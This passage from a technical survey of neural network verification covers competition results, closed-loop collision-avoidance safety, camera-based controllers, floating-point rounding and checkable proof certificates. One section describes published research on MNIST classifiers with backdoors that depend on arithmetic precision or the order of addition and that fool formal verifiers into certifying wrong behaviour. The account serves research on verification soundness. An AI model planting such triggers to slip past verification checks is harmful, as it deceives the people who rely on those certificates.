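- X − X′ lies between −ε and ε, and Y − Y′ is greater than δ.

The last statement describes a counterexample, so the network is globally robust if no values satisfy all three statements. Swapping X and X′ covers the case where Y′ is the larger output. Queries can also refer to hidden layers and specify number types. Roy and colleagues formally defined the language's grammar and meaning and checked the definitions in Agda, a proof assistant.

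### Support in the 2026 competition

Every benchmark in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 came in both versions of the VNN-LIB format. Four benchmarks in the extended track came only in VNN-LIB 2.0, with 50 instances each and about 100 seconds per instance. The table gives the counts of proofs and counterexamples that Ladner and colleagues report for the six tools that settled any of these instances.

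| Tool | Adaptive cruise control | Isomorphic ACAS Xu | Monotonic ACAS Xu | Smart turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 34 / 16 | 46 / 4 | 0 / 50 | 0 / 50 |
| Vibecheck | 32 / 17 | 34 / 4 | 0 / 50 | 0 / 50 |
| PyRAT | 32 / 17 | 40 / 0 | 0 / 50 | none |
| CORA | none | 28 / 4 | 0 / 47 | none |
| NNV | 18 / 1 | none | 0 / 50 | none |
| n2v | 23 / 16 | none | none | none |

The other seven tools settled none of these instances. Ladner and colleagues call the new format widely adopted. That description fits the main track, where tools could fall back on version 1.0, but only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck handled all four benchmarks with properties that require version 2.0. PyRAT used zonotopes designed to relate several inputs and networks.

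The cruise-control results contradict each other. α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 34 of the 50 instances, so at most 16 can have counterexamples, but Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17. None of the three tools lost points, probably because the disputed instance is a borderline case. Under the rules, a tool earns points for a counterexample that violates the property only within a small rounding tolerance, but such a counterexample doesn't invalidate another tool's proof.

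Tools refuted all 50 instances of both the monotonicity and the smart-turn benchmark, so these two of the four benchmarks do not test whether a tool can prove properties of several inputs. The isomorphic ACAS Xu benchmark is the better test. Ladner and colleagues do not describe its properties, but its name suggests that it compares networks with the same structure. α,β-CROWN proved 46 of its instances within the time limit, six more than PyRAT and twelve more than Vibecheck.

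## Safety over time: a classifier inside a control loop

A network that steers an aircraft gives a new answer every second, and each answer changes the next input, so correct individual answers do not guarantee a safe flight. Property 3 of the ACAS Xu networks, which Reluplex proved, forbids "clear of conflict" when a fast intruder approaches head-on and is less than a second away. Even a strong turn moves the aircraft sideways by less than 30 feet in that time. At equal altitude, the two aircraft therefore pass within 500 feet of each other whatever the network advises, which aviation calls a near mid-air collision, even though the property holds. Whether the aircraft gets into that position depends on the network's advice over the previous minute.

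A closed-loop property therefore covers the network and the physical system together. If the network N picks an action in each state and f describes the motion, the state changes from step to step as x_{t+1} = f(x_t, N(x_t)). With a set I of allowed starting states, a set A of forbidden states and a limit of T steps, the system is safe if

for every x₀ in I and every t from 0 to T: x_t is not in A.

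Many specifications also require the system to reach a goal, such as the centre of a runway.

### Working backwards from a collision

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) checks this property for the 45 ACAS Xu networks. The forbidden states are near mid-air collisions, with less than 500 feet of horizontal separation and no vertical separation. The starting states are all those with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, beyond the system's range.

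Bak and Tran's assumptions favour the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and at once. The two also check for collisions only once a second. Sensor or pilot error therefore cannot explain any collision they find.

The method never analyses the inside of a network. It rounds the relative position, the heading and the speeds to a grid before passing them to the network, which can then receive only finitely many inputs. Running the network on each of them replaces a proof. DLV's grid search could miss a change of class between its points, but here the rounding is part of the system, so no input lies between the points. The search has four steps:

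1. Divide the collision states into small parts. With a grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, there are 1,267,200 parts.
2. For each part, compute where both aircraft were one second earlier. For a fixed rate of turn the equations of motion are linear, so this calculation is exact.
3. Run the networks on every rounded state in that earlier set, and keep only the states in which a network really commands that turn.
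4. Repeat from the states that remain, until none are left or the aircraft are far enough apart to count as a starting state.

If every branch ends without reaching a starting state, the rounded system is safe. If one reaches a starting state, Bak and Tran simulate that encounter without rounding. If the collision no longer occurs, they halve the grid spacing and search again.

This resembles abstraction-refinement, but the rounded system does not over-approximate the original, so a proof for it does not carry over to the original networks. The proof would apply to an aircraft that had the rounding built in, which Bak and Tran suggest as a route to certification.

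### The unsafe encounters

The search found collisions within a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors, and they also occurred in the original system. In one, the intruder flies at 1,113 feet per second and the aircraft at only 140. The network commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is too slow to get away.

In another, more worrying case, a fast intruder approaches from behind while the aircraft is already moving clear of its path. The network then commands a right turn and keeps the aircraft turning for almost a minute, back into the intruder's path, until they are 254 feet apart. Without the system there would have been no collision. Safety studies usually compare the number of collisions with and without the system over many simulations, and a system can do well on that measure while still causing some collisions.

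A third encounter, 159 seconds long, points to a defect. Shortly before the collision, the angle to the intruder passes from −180 to 180 degrees. The direction barely changes, but the network's input jumps from one end of its range to the other, and the advice switches from weak left to strong right.

Bak and Tran then looked for conditions under which the system is safe. They proved the rounded system safe for aircraft speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, and the proof took 32 minutes. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found another collision in the original system, at 964, but it was marginal, with a final separation of 498.5 feet.

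Random simulation would probably have missed that case. In 150 million simulated encounters with changing vertical separation, about one in 21 million ended in a collision, and none did when the aircraft flew faster than 343 feet per second.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, correct the network instead. For HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical collision avoidance, they run the network on every entry of the lookup table it is meant to replace. They store the entries it gets wrong in a second, smaller table, which the aircraft consults first. In the best designs the network gets at least 97% of the entries right, and for HCAS the network and second table together take up almost a thousand times less space than the original table. This removes every error that the compression introduced at the grid points,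 but it does not show that the original table is safe. The corrected network still gives any advice in that table that leads to a collision.

### Pushing a set forwards

Most closed-loop verifiers work forward from the starting states rather than backward. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, attribute the neglect of backward analysis partly to the limited scalability of known techniques. Forward reachability encloses the starting states in a simple shape, such as a box. It bounds the network's outputs over the box, computes a new box containing every state these outputs can lead to, and repeats. If no box touches the forbidden set, the system is safe up to the last step computed.

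Each box contains some states that the system cannot reach, and the next step starts from all of them. Take a system with one number x as its state, where the network outputs

u = ReLU(−0.5x) − ReLU(0.5x),

which equals −0.5x, and the next state is x + u. Each step halves x. Suppose x starts between −1 and 1, and the forbidden states are those beyond ±5. A verifier that computes the range of u first and then adds it to the range of x gets [−0.5, 0.5] for u and [−1.5, 1.5] for the next state.

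| Step | True range | Computed range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±2.25 |
| 4 | ±0.06 | ±5.06 |
| 10 | ±0.001 | ±57.7 |

The verifier raises a false alarm at step 4, although the real system only gets safer. Its range for u is exact for the box at every step. The error comes from adding the highest u to the highest x, when the highest u occurs at the lowest x. CROWN's linear bounds preserve the dependence of u on x. With slope 1 for the lower line, they give x + u ≤ 0.25x + 0.25, which is at most 0.5, the true limit.

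A second kind of error remains even if the verifier handles the network perfectly. Suppose the state has two coordinates, each step rotates it by 45 degrees, and the verifier encloses the result in an axis-aligned box before the next step. If the initial set is an axis-aligned square, each box is √2 times as wide as the one before. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide.

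To avoid this, a verifier can express the bounds at a late step directly in terms of the starting state, treating the whole loop as one long network. That network soon becomes very deep. Fifty steps of a five-layer controller make 250 layers, plus the equations of motion between steps.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, apply branch and bound to this long network. Their tool, CLIPPER, puts linear upper and lower bounds on the equations of motion, as CROWN does with a ReLU, and can split either on a neuron or on the state at an intermediate step. On two test systems, splitting intermediate states as well as starting states made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller for the same number of parts. CLIPPER reports its results as boxes, and Akinwande and colleagues suspect this is why CORA, which uses more flexible shapes, does better on vehicles whose heading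 changes.

### Four tools and twelve control problems

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition, has a category for neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth edition, in which four tools tried the same 12 benchmarks as in 2025. Some have several versions, which makes 23 instances in total. The table counts the outcomes for the instances each tool reported.

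| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Together the tools settled all but two instances. CORA proved that a controller balances a pole on a cart, but only for starting ranges cut to 40% of their original size. No tool settled the spacecraft docking problem, in which the speed limit rises with the distance. Calculating speed and distance from the spacecraft's velocity and position takes squares and square roots, so the speed limit is a nonlinear condition on the system's state. The results for immrax are not fully comparable, because it assumes that the controller acts continuously rather than at fixed intervals. immrax refuted a pendulum property that the other three tools proved.

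The networks are tiny by image-classification standards. None has more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers, and the controllers have at most 12 inputs. Even so, CORA took 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes to prove that a quadrotor reaches and holds its altitude over five seconds. Sasaki and colleagues point out that verifiers can analyse larger networks in isolation. In a loop, the repeated interaction between network and motion adds to the error, especially when the controller acts often.

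Only one benchmark, VerticalCAS, has classifiers in the loop. It has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and every second the matching network outputs a new advisory on whether the pilot should climb or descend. The property requires more than 100 feet of vertical separation at each of the next ten seconds. The aircraft begins about 130 feet from the intruder's altitude and is descending towards it.

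The result depends on the pilot as well as the networks, because most advisories allow a range of accelerations. For an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the property even if the pilot always picks the worst allowed acceleration. At 22.5, the property holds for the middle acceleration but fails for the worst, and at 25.5 and 28.5 it fails for both. A failure is a loss of vertical separation at least 15 seconds before the aircraft meet, so it does not necessarily lead to a collision.

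### Safety without a time limit

Most of these proofs cover only a few seconds of operation. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer object in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) that a cruise control's safety cannot depend on the length of the trip.

A system stays safe over time if every decision preserves a condition strong enough to guarantee safety. Suppose a car is closing on another at speed v and can brake at rate B. It can avoid a crash as long as the gap is larger than v²/(2B), which is 10 metres for v = 10 m/s and B = 5 m/s². If every action of the network keeps the gap above this limit until the next action, the car never crashes. A verifier can then prove safety by checking a property of the network alone, over all states that meet the condition.

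Teuber and colleagues take such conditions from control strategies that engineers have already proved safe in a logic for physical motion, and use them to derive the network property. This property usually contains products or squares, such as v² here, but fast network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so the researchers' tool breaks it into linear queries. For vertical collision avoidance, they proved some scenarios safe for unlimited time and listed the regions with counterexamples in the others. The approach needs a proven strategy, and nobody has one for a controller that steers by camera images.

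### Replacing the camera with an image generator

For a camera-based controller, the allowed inputs are all the images the camera might deliver. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes there is no established way to describe that set mathematically, the same obstacle that makes visual classes hard to specify. A closed-loop proof also requires specifying which images correspond to which physical state.

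*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) trains a second network, a generator, to supply this link. The controller keeps a taxiing aircraft on the runway using 8 × 16 pixel images from a camera on the wing. The generator outputs an image from the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two extra numbers that represent everything else that varies, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. Joining the generator to the controller gives a network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels, so the property can be stated in metres and degrees. Ladner and colleagues still list this joined network among the VNN-COMP benchmarks of 2026.

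Katz, Corso and colleagues divide the aircraft's states into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier finds the lowest and highest steering angle over all images the generator can produce there, and the equations of motion give the cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway stays on it if its initial heading error is reasonably small. If that error is at most 10 degrees, the aircraft is near the centre line after 16 seconds. The set of reachable cells then stops changing, so this guarantee has no time limit.

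The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, and the generator's training images all came from a flight simulator and one 200-metre stretch of runway. Katz, Corso and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image that the generator can produce. These distances were mostly small but not zero, so the proof does not strictly cover even the training images, and a small pixel difference can be enough to change a network's output. Proving the controller robust to small pixel changes around every generated image would help, but they leave combining this pixel-level variation with the generator's own variation to future work.

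*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) extends the method to harder scenes. It joins several steps of the loop into one network to reduce the accumulated error, and applies this to a car that must brake before an obstacle. On the greyscale version, it leaves 38% of the starting cells undecided.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) instead uses a deterministic generator, which drops the extra inputs and produces a single image for each state. It argues that those inputs serve to make images diverse, whereas verification needs tight sets of images with a physical meaning. Because each state has only one image, the proof doesn't cover changes in lighting or weather.

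Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, keep the extra inputs but tie each to a measurable condition, such as lighting, so a proof covers a stated range of conditions. On colour driving scenes, their model's images score 0.82 for similarity to held-out images, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.49 for the earlier generator's. Their model also has less than a hundredth as many parameters.

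They also improved the verifier. With the original greyscale generator, they settled all 10,000 cells of the braking problem, proving 6,536 safe and finding a collision in 3,464. More than half of the proofs combined a forward pass with a backward pass from the collision states. The network causes few of the collisions, because at the benchmark's maximum braking rate of 7.93 m/s², no controller could stop the car in time from roughly 31% of the starting states.

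The colour version, with the new model, is about 82% settled after 550 GPU-hours. To get that far, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the controller's distance estimator, a transformer-style network, with a smaller convolutional one. In a separate test limited to 10 GPU-hours, they proved 120 cells safe with the convolutional network and 10 with the original, although the original estimates distances more than twice as accurately. Their training and test images also come from a simulator, and no formal guarantee connects the model to a real camera.

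## Proofs in real numbers and networks that run in floating point

DLV and the search by Bak and Tran run the network itself, so their results include any errors in the computer's arithmetic. Most symbolic verifiers instead reason about a network that computes with exact real numbers. In practice, networks compute in floating point, which stores a fixed number of digits and rounds after almost every operation. A property proved for the exact network can therefore fail on the floating-point network.

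### How the order of addition changes a decision

Networks commonly use 32-bit floating point, which keeps 24 binary digits of each number. Just above 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) it can represent only even numbers, so adding 1 to 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴ again. The result of a three-term sum then depends on the order:

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0, but (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1.

Suppose a classifier's margin is this sum minus 0.5. The exact margin is 0.5, so the decision is right. A computer that adds the terms in the first order gets −0.5 and picks the other class. This can happen because the margin is tiny compared with the numbers that cancel when it is computed.

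The description of a network does not fix the order in which a neuron adds its products. There may be thousands of them, and software libraries divide the work among processor cores in different ways. *TAO* (2025) notes that scheduling and merged operations can make the results vary in deployed systems.

### Backdoors that depend on the machine

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier theoretically sound if its proofs hold for the exact network, and practically sound if they hold for every output the deployed network can produce. Careful verifiers allow for their own rounding errors by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. This makes them theoretically sound, but not practically sound if the deployed network's order of addition is unknown.

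The sum 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ shows why. From left to right, every intermediate result is exact, so a verifier that follows this order concludes that the sum is exactly 2. A computer that starts with 2²⁴ and then adds the ones rounds both of them away and gets 0. The verifier could look for the order with the lowest result, but Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard. They prove that adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not always give the lowest result.

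Szász and colleagues then built networks that exploit this weakness. A detector neuron adds constants like these, so its output depends on the precision or the order of addition. In some environments, that output triggers hidden behaviour that changes the predicted class. They added such detectors to an MNIST classifier with 98.11% accuracy. One version keeps that accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic but drops to 0.11% in 32-bit. Another responds to the order of addition, which can change with the number of images processed together. On a GPU running PyTorch, its accuracy was 0.11% when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten.

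Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers on 100 images, including β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, whose methods are part of α,β-CROWN. A verifier passed only if it declared none of the images robust. The results depended on the backdoor:

- All eight failed on the precision backdoor.
- All eight passed on the easiest of three order-dependent backdoors, because their bounds happened to cover the hidden behaviour.
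- MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN failed on the second, which was active in one of the eight environments tested.
- All eight failed on the third, but it was not active in any of those environments, so this failure is so far theoretical.

Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because the deployed network would still round. Szász and colleagues expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions about the deployment. If the precision, rounding and order of addition are fixed and known, interval bounds computed in the same order are practically sound. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors are easier to bound, but they do not build a verifier of either kind. According to *TAO*, a tool called FPRev can recover the order of addition from existing software and hardware, and some libraries enforce reproducible results but run more slowly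 as a result.

### A certificate that allows for rounding

These backdoors require someone to choose the weights maliciously. Murray also looked for false certificates on ordinary networks in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), using a formally verified certifier that computes in exact arithmetic. On classifiers for MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, the false certificates occurred at L2 radii of about two millionths or less. At the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search found no counterexample for any certified test image.

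Murray then added a million to the bias of every neuron in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in floating point the large values cause large rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images as robust. The search found counterexamples for 24 of them. On a CIFAR-10 network altered in the same way, the search refuted 7.9% of the certificates.

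To prevent such errors, Murray's certifier requires a larger margin:

computed margin − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

L is the Lipschitz constant of the exact margin. E₁ bounds the rounding error at the original image, and E₂ bounds it at every other input within ε. Both are necessary because rounding errors occur when the network computes the known margin and when it processes the changed image.

The method uses a standard error bound that holds for every order of addition, so it doesn't need to search for the worst one. For a short sum, the error is at most roughly the number of additions times 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of the absolute values. For 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴, this gives 3 × 2⁻²⁴ × 2²⁵ = 6, so the computed result must be between about −4 and 8. That range is wide, but it includes the 0 that the interval calculation missed.

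The new certifier certifies nothing on the altered networks at the standard radii. Allowing for rounding lowers the share of certified images only from 95.7% to 95.5% on the ordinary MNIST network, but from 46.1% to 18.9% on CIFAR-10, mainly because the inputs are large relative to the radius. Also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic to measure the actual rounding errors raises the CIFAR-10 share to 33.0%. Certification takes a few milliseconds per image, but the method covers only fully connected networks and certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but not the Python program that implements it.

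### Verifying the program itself

Another approach is to verify the code that runs the network. General software verifiers can reason about every rounding step in a C program, and the program also specifies the order of operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tests eight of these verifiers on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs that range from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters.

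Some properties that hold in exact arithmetic fail in floating point. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x increases. In 32-bit arithmetic, it equals 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.9374999 at x = 15.000003. For functions of a single number, Manino and colleagues could check such properties by trying every 32-bit input, about four billion values. When they translated VNN-COMP networks into C, they had to drop two of 208 refuted properties because the known counterexamples no longer violated them.

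Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time per program. The table shows the results for the 2024 versions.

| Verifier | Correct proofs | Correct refutations | False proofs | False alarms | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
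| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 0 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

CBMC solved the most programs, but 28% of its reported violations were false alarms. ESBMC, which Manino and colleagues help develop, solved the most of any tool that gave no wrong answers.

Network size is the main obstacle. The verifiers averaged 42% correct answers on single layers with two to ten inputs, but less than 10% on every group of complete networks. In a group of networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound, ESBMC proved properties only for networks with layers four neurons wide, which have fewer than 80 parameters. On control networks from VNN-COMP, with 64 to 256 neurons per layer, only CBMC gave any correct answers, for 80 of 296 properties.

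Newer versions have not been consistently better. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 programs but gave ten wrong answers, and the 2026 version gave none but solved only 114.

### Which counterexamples count

Rounding also makes verification competitions harder to judge. The organisers' software may add numbers in a different order from the verifier and so compute a slightly different output for the same counterexample. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP therefore accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by no more than a small tolerance, even if the input was slightly outside the allowed region.

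A tolerance on inputs enlarges the region, which changes the property being checked. The two-input classifier from the first section is robust around (1, 0) at every L∞ radius below 5/6, including 0.8333. With an input tolerance of 0.0001, a tool could submit the point (0.1666, 0.1666) as a counterexample, since it is 0.8334 away and has a margin of −0.0004. Another tool's proof for radius 0.8333 would still be correct, so the judges would have to accept two contradictory answers.

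Since 2026 the input must satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime and check the output. A tool earns full points even if the output misses a violation by up to 10⁻⁴, but only an exact violation counts against another tool's proof. At radius 0.83332, for example, the point (0.16668, 0.16668) is inside the region and has a margin of 0.00008, so it would earn points even though the classifier is robust there.

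Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise. Using one fixed software setup makes the verdicts reproducible, but the reference output is itself rounded, so another implementation could still classify a borderline case differently.

### Proofs that a small program can check

A claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check than a counterexample, because it depends on a large verifier that may contain bugs or make rounding errors of its own. Verifying the whole verifier is usually impractical. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) therefore recommends that verifiers output a certificate, so that users need to trust only a small, separate checking program.

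A certificate for the two-input classifier at radius 0.75 could consist of a split along x₁ = x₂ and a list of multipliers for each half. In the half where x₁ ≥ x₂, the checker takes these inequalities from the network, the region and the split, and multiplies each by the number given:

- z₃ ≥ z₁ + 3z₂, times 3
- z₄ ≥ 0, times 1
- z₁ ≥ x₁ + x₂, times 3
- z₂ ≥ x₁ − x₂, times 9
- x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, times 6
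- x₁ ≥ 0.25, times 6

When the checker adds them up, the other terms cancel, leaving 3z₃ + z₄ ≥ 1.5. The margin is 3z₃ + z₄ − 1, so it is at least 0.5 and this half contains no counterexample. The multiplier 6 for the split is the β that α,β-CROWN would use there. Checking the multipliers takes only multiplication and addition, even when finding them takes a long search.

Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, used the lemma to make Marabou produce certificates. Each certificate is a tree of case splits with a list of multipliers at every leaf, plus lemmas for conclusions that depend on a ReLU's shape, such as "if the output is at most 5, so is the input". On ACAS Xu, producing certificates added an average of 5.7% to the running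 time.

The certificates can be very large. In the tests in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of 180 ACAS Xu queries with 16 GB available. Many of the stored lemmas play no part in the final proof, and others tighten a bound more than the proof needs. On queries that all versions solved, removing both kinds cut the average certificate from 302,000 lists of multipliers to 53,000. Checking time fell from 66 seconds to 8, but verification took 11% longer. Memory failures fell to 11, although another 21 queries then reached the five-hour time limit.

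The checker has to be reliable too. Marabou's built-in checker is written in C++ and has not been formally verified. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) presents a checker written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, but a full check took about 150 times as long as with the C++ checker. In the tests for *Marabou 2.0* (2024), the C++ checker confirmed more than 99.99% of 1.46 million proof-tree leaves, and a separate trusted solver had to confirm the rest.

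Few verification results come with certificates. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues tested the certificate-producing version of Marabou on every VNN-COMP benchmark where it runs reasonably well, but there were only four, and the largest network they describe has 1,750 hidden neurons. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls for certificates from more verifiers, including those that give probabilistic guarantees. Marabou's certificates describe the network in exact arithmetic, so checking them can reveal errors in the verifier but does not account for rounding in the deployed network.

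Certificates could be smaller if they described a simplified network. In 2025 Elboher and colleagues proposed a certificate with two parts. One proves the property for the simplified network, and the other proves that the simplified network over-approximates the original.

In the example from the section on abstraction-refinement, with inputs between 0 and 1, CORA can replace the neuron ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with the interval [0, 1]. One part of the certificate proves that ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) plus any number in this interval is at most 3.5. The other part lets the checker confirm that the removed neuron's output always lies in [0, 1]. Marabou can treat the interval as an extra input between 0 and 1, so it can already produce the first part.

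Elboher and colleagues propose generating a certificate only after an ordinary verifier has proved the property on the simplified network, which avoids wasted work on simplifications that are too coarse. They expect smaller certificates but have not yet implemented the scheme or measured its computational overhead.
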